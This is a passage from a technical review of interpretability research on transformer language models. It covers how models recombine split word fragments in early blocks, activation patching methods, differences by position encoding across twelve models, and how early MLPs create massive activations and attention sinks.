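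Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which states carry information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can override that fact. Many layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit to one layer may outweigh the others' contributions. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited layer.

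Models also differ in whether factual recall depends more on early attention or early MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked each type of sublayer in turn. In most GPT-type models and in Llama 3.1 8B, blocking the early MLPs impaired factual recall. In most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B, early attention was critical instead. Since the two Llama models gave different results, model family alone doesn't explain the difference. As with the layer deletions, the damage doesn't show that the blocked sublayer stores the facts.

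### A class name spread over several tokens

The accounts of words, names and facts so far all give the last token a special role. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern for drug classes. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model based on Llama. They prompted the models to choose which of two compounds belongs to a class, such as "vasoconstrictor agents". They paired each prompt with one that named another class, such as "bronchoconstrictor agents", which reversed the correct answer.

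Khwaja and colleagues copied activations from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measured how far the model's preference moved to the other answer, where 1 is a complete change. Patching in the first ten layers affected the answer, most strongly at tokens in the middle of the class name. Replacing the outputs of about ten neighbouring MLPs at once had an average maximum effect of 0.76 at the class name, close to the 0.80 at the final token of the prompt.

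This differs from what Meng and colleagues found, but the experiments also disrupted the prompts differently. Meng's team added noise to every token of the subject. In the example above, both class names end in "agents", so copying that word from one prompt to the other at the model's input changes nothing, while copying a token that differs restores part of the original question. The middle tokens may therefore have a strong effect in early layers only because that is where the names differ. If the effect persists through several layers, however, later parts of the model must still be using information from the middle of the name.

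Khwaja and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish opposite classes, such as "adrenergic alpha-agonists" and "adrenergic alpha-antagonists". With the raw embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes on single tokens reached only 52% accuracy for this pair and 63% for stimulants and depressants of the central nervous system. Probes on the sum of the vectors of all tokens in the name reached 100%, even before the first block. The researchers conclude that the meaning of a drug class is distributed across tokens and already present in the embeddings.

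A classifier can get perfect scores on this test without any knowledge of pharmacology, because each class was a single name that appeared in 300 prompts. The sum of a name's embeddings is the same every time, and it differs between the two names because their tokens differ. Classifiers given a single token do poorly at this stage because the names share tokens, and a shared token has the same embedding under both labels. To show that the sum represents a drug class and not a particular string, a probe would have to correctly classify names that were absent from its training data.

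### Decodable information and used information

The probes on raw embeddings succeeded before any block had run, so their success can't show what the model does with the information. Patchscopes gives stronger evidence, because the model's own layers have to use the copied vector. But they use it in a prompt that researchers designed, and the model may never use the vector that way in ordinary text. The results also depend on which inputs are selected, which Kamoda and colleagues give as a reason for studying detokenization from the weights instead.

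To test whether Llama 2 7B uses the words they had decoded, Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that seemed to produce those words. They split words such as "eating" into two pieces, "eat" and "ing". At the second piece, they zeroed only the MLP outputs that decoded as the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could decode from the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

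This result follows partly from the method. The researchers selected outputs that pointed toward the word's embedding, removed them, then measured whether the state was still closest to that embedding. We would expect a drop even if the model did not use the word.

Their other test avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers. They asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It was right for 95% of the unsplit names and 88% of the split ones. Zeroing random MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 74%, and zeroing those that decoded as the country's name reduced it to 41%. The gap between 74% and 41% is good evidence that the model needs the outputs that decode as the name to recall the capital. The evidence would be stronger if the random outputs had also matched the selected ones in size and depth. Busigin and Pinter swapped activations between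 runs to study how attention and MLPs produce these name outputs.

Kaplan and colleagues also showed that the model can use decoded words as ordinary input. They converted the hidden states of split words into new rows for Llama 2 7B's embedding table and output matrix, using linear maps fitted on existing tokens and refined in a short training run, and kept all the original weights fixed. Each of these words then took up one token instead of several, which shortened the texts by 10.5–14.5%. Next-token accuracy barely changed, falling from 52.2% to 51.9% on English Wikipedia text and from 53.5% to 53.2% on Arabic. When they instead made each new row by averaging the embeddings of the word's fragments, accuracy on the Arabic text fell to 21.1%. The hidden states therefore contain information about the word that the average lacks, and the model can use it when it arrives as a single token.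 In normal use, the model can also attend to the word's earlier fragments, so this experiment doesn't show how much it relies on the last token alone.

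## Swapping activations between paired words

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention first gathers a split word's earlier fragments at the position of the last one, and the MLPs then retrieve the whole word. Their MLP deletions support the second step. To test the first, they measured attention in Llama 2 7B on 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the last token attended strongly to the first, more strongly than a whole word attends to the word before it. In later layers this attention fell by up to 90%, to below the level for whole words.

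Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not whether the rest of the model uses that information. Busigin and Pinter tested the two steps separately by copying activations between runs on words that share one of their two tokens.

### How activation patching works

Copying activations between runs is called activation patching, and Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is one form of it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves toward the source's answer.

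The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" have the same language and grammar, and both are completed by a location, so patching between them picks out components that respond to the landmark. Components that do the same thing in both runs have no effect when swapped, even if the model can't work without them. Deleting a component removes everything it contributes, including what is the same in both runs.

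The direction of the copy also affects what the experiment tests. Denoising copies an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, to test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the other direction, to test whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first block copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second block responds to the combination.

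Suppose the other prompt consists of two random words. Denoising the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron's output restores "Prize", because the neuron had received both words in the source run. Noising any of these parts breaks the prediction. If either of two components can produce the prediction alone, noising one of them has no effect, but denoising either one restores the prediction.

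Processing a split word resembles the "Nobel Peace" circuit, because the model needs both fragments. Busigin and Pinter's main experiments use denoising, so they can miss a component that is necessary but not sufficient. A large effect from a later component may also partly reflect computation in earlier ones.

### Canonicity

To measure whether the model has recombined a word, Busigin and Pinter took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and ran each one both whole and split. They call the similarity between the two results canonicity. For Llama 2 7B, it is

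$$\mathrm{canonicity}=\cos\big(h^{(31)}_{\text{last fragment}},\ h^{(31)}_{\text{whole word}}\big),$$

where $h^{(31)}$ is the residual stream after the 31st of the model's 32 blocks. They stopped one block before the end because the last block reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

The higher a split word's canonicity, the more often the model makes the same prediction as for the whole word. The most likely next token was the same for 78% of split words in the fifth with the highest canonicity, and for 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does for the whole word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", which suggests that it treats the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

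The reference is the model's own representation of the word, so canonicity measures consistency, not correctness. If the model represents a rare whole word incorrectly and its split form in the same way, canonicity is high. Busigin and Pinter also point out that a split word's state could differ from the reference and still support sensible predictions. Canonicity would count this as a partial failure.

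### Why each pair shares a token

The experiments on Llama 2 7B use 12,663 pairs of split words whose canonicities differ by at least 0.30. About half the pairs share their last token, as "po|or" (0.91) and "err|or" (0.48) do. The vector at "or" starts out the same in both runs, and an MLP works on one position at a time. Any difference that develops at "or" must therefore come from the first token, and only attention can bring it there.

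The other pairs, such as "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51), share their first token. Since "fo" can't attend to what follows it, its vectors are identical in both runs at every depth. Attention at the last position therefore has the same information to collect from "fo", and the difference between the runs starts with the last token.

Attention outputs could still differ in these pairs, because the last token produces the query that determines how much weight "fo" receives. In the second block, Busigin and Pinter found that the attention outputs at the last position had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 within pairs, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. For head 27 (heads are numbered from 0), the figures were 0.998 and 0.144, so this head's output depends almost entirely on the first token.

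In their main experiments, they copied from the successful word's run into the failed word's run and measured how closely the result resembled the successful word. The score is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes,

$$G=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}}-c_{\text{failed}}},$$

where each $c$ is the similarity to the successful word's single-token state. Without a patch, this similarity averages about 0.43 in the failed run and 0.95 in the successful one. A patch that closes half the gap raises it to about 0.7.

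### Two steps in the second block

When the first tokens differed, copying the second block's attention output at the last position closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component did. Copying parts of the first block had no effect, which fits Lad and colleagues' view that joining starts right after that block.

When the pairs shared their first token, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. Copying attention the other way, from the failed word into the successful one, lowered the similarity only from 0.94 to 0.92. Patching the second block's MLP output closed 53% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries information from the first fragment and the MLP combines it with the last fragment.

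The patches also changed the model's predictions. The attention patch raised agreement with the successful word's most likely next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% in the successful split. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. The MLP patch raised agreement from 1.9% to 26.8%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that the choice of metric and method can change what patching appears to show, so it helps that canonicity and next-token predictions agree here.

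The result seems fairly specific to split words. Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" paired with "a cat". On a measure that works for both kinds of input, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words. But "the cat" isn't a unit with its own meaning. Compound terms such as "social security" would be a more demanding comparison, because Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for such phrases in the second to fourth blocks of Pythia models. If the patch had a large effect on them too, the second block would be joining familiar sequences in general.

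The evidence for the MLP's role is less direct than for attention's. When Busigin and Pinter copy the MLP output for "fo|lder" into the run on "fo|od", the copied vector reflects both fragments, so some of its effect could come from information about "lder" alone rather than from combining the two. Their control used the MLP output from an unrelated word, which closed 12% of the gap, but that word usually had a different last token as well. A better control would be a word that ends in "lder" but starts differently. If its MLP output moved the result toward "folder" just as far, the patch would mainly be supplying information about the last fragment.

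Pairs with different first tokens provide some evidence against this explanation. In these pairs, MLP patches closed up to 28% of the gap, with the peak in the third block. The last token was the same in both runs, so the MLP outputs must depend on the first token, though some information about it could be passing through the MLPs without being combined with anything.

Putting the "po" signal into the run on "err|or" produces nearly the same state at "or" as a normal run on "po|or", but putting the MLP output for "folder" at the position of "od" creates a mixture that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such states are common in patching experiments and can activate circuits that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites related work in which interaction effects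 grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. Both concerns apply more to the MLP result.

### Three heads and a weak signal

Most of the attention effect comes from three heads in the second block. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, considerably more than the 24% obtained by adding the separate effects. The heads therefore seem to write parts of a signal that has the most effect when all the parts are present.

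*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into smaller components. In an early layer of the model it studies, several heads attend to the previous token. Removing one component of the query weights greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. An individual head may therefore be the wrong unit for describing how a model collects nearby fragments.

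In Llama 2 7B, almost all of the three heads' effect came from the value vectors at the first fragment. Patching the heads' queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little. Attention patterns may still matter, because the two words in each pair have the same last token, so the heads probably attend to the first fragment to a similar degree in both runs, and patching can't detect the effect of a component that is the same in both.

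The signal barely resembles the embedding of the whole word. The vectors that the three heads write have an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with that embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe this as a small nudge in the right direction. Recombination tends to succeed more often when the combined output of the three heads points more closely toward the embedding (rank correlation 0.52).

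Replacing the attention output closes half of the gap, which suggests that the heads carry a lot of information even though their output only weakly resembles "poor". They can identify the first fragment as "po" by writing a vector in any direction that the MLP can detect, whether or not it points toward "poor". In pairs that share a first token, the heads write nearly the same vector for the word that is recombined successfully and the word that isn't, so this signal doesn't generally indicate that recombination succeeded.

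### Does the MLP look the word up?

Busigin and Pinter next tested whether the second block's MLP retrieves a discrete entry for each word, like a dictionary, an idea they associate with Geva and colleagues and with Kaplan and colleagues. They multiplied the MLP's output at the last fragment by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha=1$, the normal setting, and then declined. Because they found no threshold or sudden step, they reject the dictionary idea.

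This test can't distinguish the two accounts. If $h$ is the residual stream before the MLP and $m$ is the MLP's output, later blocks receive

$$h+\alpha m.$$

Even if the MLP had fetched $m$ from a table with one entry per word, increasing $\alpha$ would move this sum smoothly toward the entry. The experiment shows that later blocks respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's output, but not how the MLP produced it. A more informative test would vary the input, for example by gradually shifting the attention signal at "or" from "err" to "po". A discrete lookup would switch abruptly from one entry to the other, whereas a continuous transformation would pass through intermediate outputs.

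The earlier accounts are also less discrete than the contrast makes them seem. Geva and colleagues' formula multiplies each neuron's value vector by an activation that can vary continuously. Kaplan and colleagues call their inner lexicon "soft" because it builds a word from several vectors, possibly in more than one layer, and they distinguish it from a key-value dictionary.

Setting $\alpha=0$ in the scaling experiment removes this MLP's output, but canonicity falls only to 0.78, about a third of the way from the successful average of 0.95 to the failed average of 0.43. The rest of the model can therefore keep canonicity fairly high without the MLP. Later blocks may normally contribute this much, or they may compensate when the MLP is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such compensation, or backup behaviour, in other circuits, where it makes a deleted component look less important than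 it is.

Zeroing the first block's MLP output does comparable damage, so the second block may need what the first MLP adds at "or", regardless of what came before it. The experiments support the claim that the second block is the first to make effective use of the earlier fragment, but they don't show that it recombines the word by itself. From the fifth block on, zeroing any single MLP output leaves canonicity above 0.93.

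### Relays in longer words

Busigin and Pinter also split words into three to six tokens. They made pairs that differ only in their first token, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They then copied the whole residual stream at the last position, one block at a time, to see when it contained enough information to recover the successful word. For two-token words, the patch closed 80% of the gap by the third block. This took until the sixth block for three-token words and the seventh for six-token words. The third token adds about three blocks, and each further token adds less than one.

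The differing token's distance from the end of the word matters, as well as the word's length. In three-token words that differ only in the middle token, the patch reached 80% by the fourth block, two blocks earlier than when the first token differed.

A likely reason is that the middle fragments pass information along. In "part|ic|ipa|tion", the position of "ic" can collect information about "part", and later positions can then collect it from "ic". To test this, Busigin and Pinter used noising: they replaced the residual stream at a middle fragment in the successful run with the one from the failed run. Both runs have the same token there, so any harm must come from changing the information that position had gathered about the first token.

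In five-token words, each middle position mattered for only two or three blocks, and those blocks were about one block deeper for each position further right. The timing was the same in three- and four-token words, so it depends on a fragment's place in the word, not the word's length. We would expect this if the information travels from left to right.

Each relay matters little on its own. When Busigin and Pinter replaced all the middle positions together, canonicity at the last position fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In five-token words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops, so the relays can partly substitute for one another. In such cases, noising one component at a time underestimates its importance.

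These percentages are fractions of the full canonicity, which is well above zero even for failed words, so they aren't comparable with the share of the gap closed. If five-token words have averages similar to those of two-token words, a 21% drop would be about 40% of the gap between success and failure. The relays would then carry a substantial part of the signal, and the rest would reach the last fragment directly.

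### Depth in twelve models

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. The table lists the results for pairs with different first tokens, with blocks counted from one. The "after block 2" column gives the share of the gap closed by copying the residual stream at the last fragment after the second block. The last two columns give the first block at which this patch closes at least 80% of the gap.

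| Model | Position encoding | Blocks | After block 2 | 80%, two tokens | 80%, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 82.8% | 2 | 6 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 24 | 74.0% | 4 | 7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 62.2% | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 32 | 60.5% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 59.9% | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 26 | 51.9% | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 6 | 18 |
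| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 25.8% | 8 | 12 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 15.7% | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 2.3% | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 8 | 18 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize this as layers 1–5 for models with RoPE and layers 5–10 for models with learned absolute positions, numbering layers from zero. For two-token words, the difference is clearest after the second block, where the patch closes at least half the gap in every RoPE model but at most about a quarter in every model with learned positions.

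To follow each step separately, they also patched the first fragment's position and the MLP outputs. Later positions stopped depending on the first fragment's position after the first few blocks in the RoPE models, and after roughly the sixth to ninth block in the models with learned positions. In every model, the MLPs that mattered most came while this dependence lasted or just after it ended, which is consistent with attention delivering the signal before the MLPs combine it.

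Busigin and Pinter compared other properties, including width, number of blocks, number of parameters, training data and tokenizer, but none of them separates the two groups. The design of the blocks doesn't either, since Llama 2 is serial and Pythia is parallel. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training dataset, but the patch after the second block closes 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J and only 4.0% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is more than four times as large, but size is an unlikely explanation because Pythia 410M, which is smaller than GPT-Neo, reaches 74.0%.

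Busigin and Pinter suggest that RoPE lets a head in the second block select the previous position sharply and transfer the signal in one step. They think a model with learned absolute positions must first compute which position is the previous one, and that this spreads the transfer over several blocks. They say this explanation fits all twelve models but is untested.

Earlier findings support parts of this explanation. Barbero and colleagues showed that RoPE's fast rotations can produce a sharp previous-token head, and they found one in Gemma 7B's first block. Kamoda and colleagues found that attention in GPT-2's first block generally favours the last few positions. GPT-2 can therefore favour nearby tokens from the start, so if the explanation is right, its early blocks must lack precision.

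BLOOM fits this account less well. It uses ALiBi, which gives heads direct information about distance, as RoPE does, and it is close to the RoPE models on two-token words after the second block. But on four-token words it needs 18 blocks, as many as GPT-2 XL. Busigin and Pinter suggest that ALiBi encodes position less sharply. BLOOM is the only ALiBi model tested, so its results could also reflect something else about the model. The paper also lists 8,933 single-token English words for both BLOOM and Llama 2, which would be a surprising coincidence because their tokenizers differ.

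The comparison has a small effective sample because the twelve models come from eight families, and models in the same family share many design choices. Pair selection also varied, with a minimum difference in canonicity of 0.30 in Llama 2 but only 0.05 in GPT-Neo, so GPT-Neo's pairs may contrast success and failure less clearly.

The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different position encodings. A test that needs less compute would be to control which RoPE frequencies the heads can use, as *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* did. If the explanation is right, removing the fast frequencies from the second block's heads in Llama 2 should disrupt or delay recombination, while removing the slow ones should have much less effect.

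### Predicting failure from early activations

If the early blocks largely determine whether recombination succeeds, the outcome should be predictable from their activations. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged the residual vectors at the last fragment for each group. The probe is the direction between the two averages,

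$$\hat d=\frac{\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}\rVert}.$$

A new word's score is how far its vector extends along this direction. After the third block of Llama 2 7B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for split words placed in Wikipedia sentences. When Busigin and Pinter shuffled the labels, the area fell to about 0.5, or chance level. A direction fitted on isolated words reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, the area ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

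These scores overstate how well the probe would work as a warning system, because the test leaves out the middle 60% of words, which are the hardest to classify. The test and training sets also share fragments, even though they have no words in common. The probe could learn that a word whose last fragment is a single letter, such as "advance|d" or "show|n", tends to fail. That would help it predict failures without detecting whether the fragments had combined. But accuracy rises through the early blocks and levels off around the depth that patching identified, so the probe is probably using more than the last fragment's embedding.

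### Words that the tokenizer always splits

All of these experiments use words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, because measuring canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison. In ordinary text, the model rarely receives "poor" as "po" and "or", but it regularly receives rare words, technical terms and names in pieces. Detokenization probably matters most for these words, and Busigin and Pinter say that their method can't show whether the same mechanism handles them.

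The model has seen the usual fragments of such words far more often in training, so it may join them more reliably or in a different way. Kaplan and colleagues tested naturally and artificially split words differently, so their decoding results can't show whether it does. In their tests, the states of artificially split words most resembled the whole-word embeddings only near the middle of the network. This is consistent with the early depth that Busigin and Pinter found, because a state may not resemble the word's embedding until well after it contains enough information for later blocks to recover the word.

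Some evidence from natural text suggests that the attention step is similar. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) examined Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from web pages without changing any activations. They scored each head's contribution by how close the vector it adds to the residual stream is to the resulting sum. For some heads near the bottom of the network, most of the contribution came from earlier fragments of the same word, and these heads contributed almost nothing at a word's first fragment. These subword-merging heads were among the most important in their layers. The lower layers also had previous-token heads.

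Ferrando and Voita preferred this method partly because patching results depend on which contrast researchers choose. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, for example, the same attention patch closes 53% of the gap with one kind of pair and 1% with the other. But this method provides weaker evidence than an intervention, because a head that contributes a large vector may not be necessary for recovering the word. Researchers could test the attention step without a single-token reference by deleting the subword-merging heads and checking whether the model can still repeat naturally split words.

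## Measuring activation size: how early MLPs mark the first token

In many autoregressive models, one of the first few MLPs writes a vector at the first token that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. The vector is almost the same whatever the text is about. The token then becomes an attention sink, meaning that later heads direct much of their attention to it. Researchers found this by measuring the size of values in the residual stream, without decoding what they represent. This computation often happens in the same blocks that join word fragments, though it has little to do with that process.

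### Four values that Llama 2 needs

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They defined a massive activation as a value with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The massive values always occur in the same two of the 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or newline.

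Sun and colleagues then changed only these values, at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts changed almost nothing, and zeroing the same number of typical values did no harm either. The model depends on these values but not on how they vary between texts. They therefore work like a constant bias, and zeroing them ruins the model by removing that constant.

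### From the first position to an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models produce the massive values. Rotary encoding gives no absolute position, but the first token is the only one that can't attend to anything else. Every head gives it an attention weight of 1 on itself, so the attention output is the same linear function of its normalized vector $x_1$ in every text:

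$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_1)=\sum_h x_1 W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}.$$

Other tokens usually receive a mixture of several tokens' values. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2 7B's first heads widen this difference. In these heads, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so the token attends mostly to other tokens when there are any. After this attention sublayer, a single neuron in the first MLP perfectly separates first tokens from the rest.

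Almost any token triggers the mechanism when it comes first. When Sun and colleagues (2026) put each vocabulary entry in the first position, at least 98.4% of entries developed massive activations in all seven models. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed in training. Full stops and newlines can also trigger it later in the text, because they attend strongly to themselves in early blocks, which makes them resemble a first token.

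An early MLP then amplifies the marked vector. In Llama and Qwen models the MLP has a gate,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. For the first token in Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely changes its input, so the MLP multiplies two linear functions of $x$. In the few dimensions that become massive, the output is approximately

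$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is a direction that these dimensions nearly share. Doubling the vector's component along $s$ quadruples the output. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$. Because these dimensions nearly share $s$, their massive values appear together and in fixed proportions. Later blocks write far smaller values into these dimensions, so the massive values persist until a block near the end cancels them (the 31st of 32 in Llama 2 7B).

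Normalization turns the result into an input for the next attention sublayer that barely depends on which token was there. In Llama 2 7B, the massive values average 2,557 and −1,507. If every other entry is about 0.2, normalization without the learned scale divides the vector by about 46. The massive values become 55 and −32, and the others shrink to about 0.004.

A constant vector produces a constant key, and many heads learn queries that match it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys are unusually short but point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which keeps their attention scores high. According to *House of Cards* (2024), queries tend to point away from other tokens' keys. The first token's value vectors are also small, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

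*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes an attention head in the first block of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply and adds a large vector. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker, which has the smallest value vector, so the head does almost nothing. No MLP runs before this head, so it must detect the marker from its embedding. An attention sink can therefore form without an MLP first writing a massive activation.

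### Where the amplification happens

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's vector grew abruptly at one block in every model they examined. The table combines their results with those of the other studies and counts blocks from one.

| Model | Block that writes the large vector | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | Sun and colleagues (2024); Sun and colleagues (2026); Yona and colleagues |
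| Llama 2 13B | 4 | Sun and colleagues (2024); Sun and colleagues (2026) |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | Shi and colleagues; Yona and colleagues |
| Phi-3 Mini and DeepSeek 7B Chat | 2 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4, or 4 and 5 | Shi and colleagues; Sun and colleagues (2026) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | Shi and colleagues; Sun and colleagues (2026) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2 | Yona and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 (base), 7 (Instruct) | Shi and colleagues |

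The studies mostly agree, but not on Llama 3. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, prevented massive activations in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP's output at the beginning-of-sequence marker. The studies used different versions of the model. The first MLP may also only prepare a vector that a later MLP amplifies, in which case removing its output would stop the growth even if most of it happens later.

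In Qwen3 8B, block 7 writes the massive activation, which may explain the model's fragile region. Garcia's weight-copying test gave no finite result for two pairs of neighbouring blocks, and both pairs include block 7. The model may fail there because a constant is missing or misplaced, not because block 7 does unusually complex work on the text.

To separate the roles of normalization and the MLP, Shi and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, where the growth also happens in block 7. Before that block, the normalization that precedes the MLP enlarges all tokens about equally. In block 7 it enlarges the first token far more, because that token's largest entries fall in dimensions with large learned scales. They then measured how concentrated each vector is after the MLP's gate, up and down projections:

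$$C=\sum_i\left(\frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}\right)^2.$$

This measure equals 1 if only one entry is nonzero and $1/d$ if all $d$ entries are the same size. The gap between the first token and the others peaked in block 7 after all three projections. In Llama 2 7B, the gate and up projections respond to nearly the same direction, and a few very large weights in the down projection write the product of the two into the massive dimensions.

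When Shi and colleagues removed the normalization, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. When they removed the MLP, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded with depth. They conclude that the MLP generates and sustains the activation and that normalization adjusts its size, but the large values that appeared without the MLP must have come from somewhere else. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with extra attention sublayers in place of all its MLPs, and it still developed values up to 637, compared with 3,818 in their standard model. These values grew over several layers, so an MLP makes the growth larger and more sudden but isn't essential.

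The exact trigger is still under study. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the onset depends on whether a single entry of the MLP's input passes a threshold. It also argues that an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

Shi and colleagues suspected that a nearly constant first token makes attention too rigid. Their method zeroes some of that token's entries before attention, choosing the dimensions with the largest normalization scales. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, zeroing 10% of the dimensions without further training raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.89. Zeroing the largest activations instead reduced accuracy on a two-choice test of physical reasoning from 80.3% to 49.2%, about chance. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method slightly lowered all five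 scores when applied without further training. These results are weak evidence that rigidity does harm, but they confirm that the model depends on its massive values.

### When a repeated word looks like the first token

Some language models fail when asked to repeat one word many times. Yona and colleagues give an example in which Llama 1 repeats "poem" for a while and then writes about the 19th-century United States. They trace the failure to how the first attention sublayer detects the first token.

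Suppose a short prompt precedes a long run of the same token. Rotary encoding changes queries and keys but not values, so in the first block every copy has the same value $v$. If a head at the last copy gives the prompt a total weight of $\varepsilon$, its output before the output matrix is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,v+\varepsilon\,\bar v_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $\bar v_{\text{prompt}}$ is the weighted average of the prompt's values. As the run gets longer, $\varepsilon$ approaches zero and the output approaches $v$. This is exactly what the token would receive if it were alone at the start of the text. The head still attends to other tokens, but they are all copies of the current one.

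The MLP neurons that amplify the first token also amplify the copies, and later heads attend to the copies as sinks. This took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Yona and colleagues tested the explanation by zeroing the suspected neurons, which greatly reduced the large vectors at both the first token and the copies. They also designed a repair for Llama 2 7B that doesn't change the first token's processing. It reuses one neuron's activation from the second token at every later position, so the neuron can't mark later tokens as first. The repair reduced the failure in their examples and changed scores on five benchmarks by less than one point.

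Some words, including "bit" and "dust", did not become sinks in Llama 2 even after many repetitions. The mathematical argument applies to every token, but only as the number of repetitions approaches infinity, so these words may need more repetitions. Yona and colleagues also found that the first attention sublayer worked this way only in Llama 2, although the other models had similar amplifying neurons.

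### Competing explanations of sinks

Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed that training produces sinks because sinks supply a constant bias. Sink tokens add nearly the same vector at every position, which fits this proposal. When Sun and colleagues gave each head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same. But the extra key also gives a head somewhere to put unused attention, so the result fits equally well with the idea that sinks let heads do nothing.

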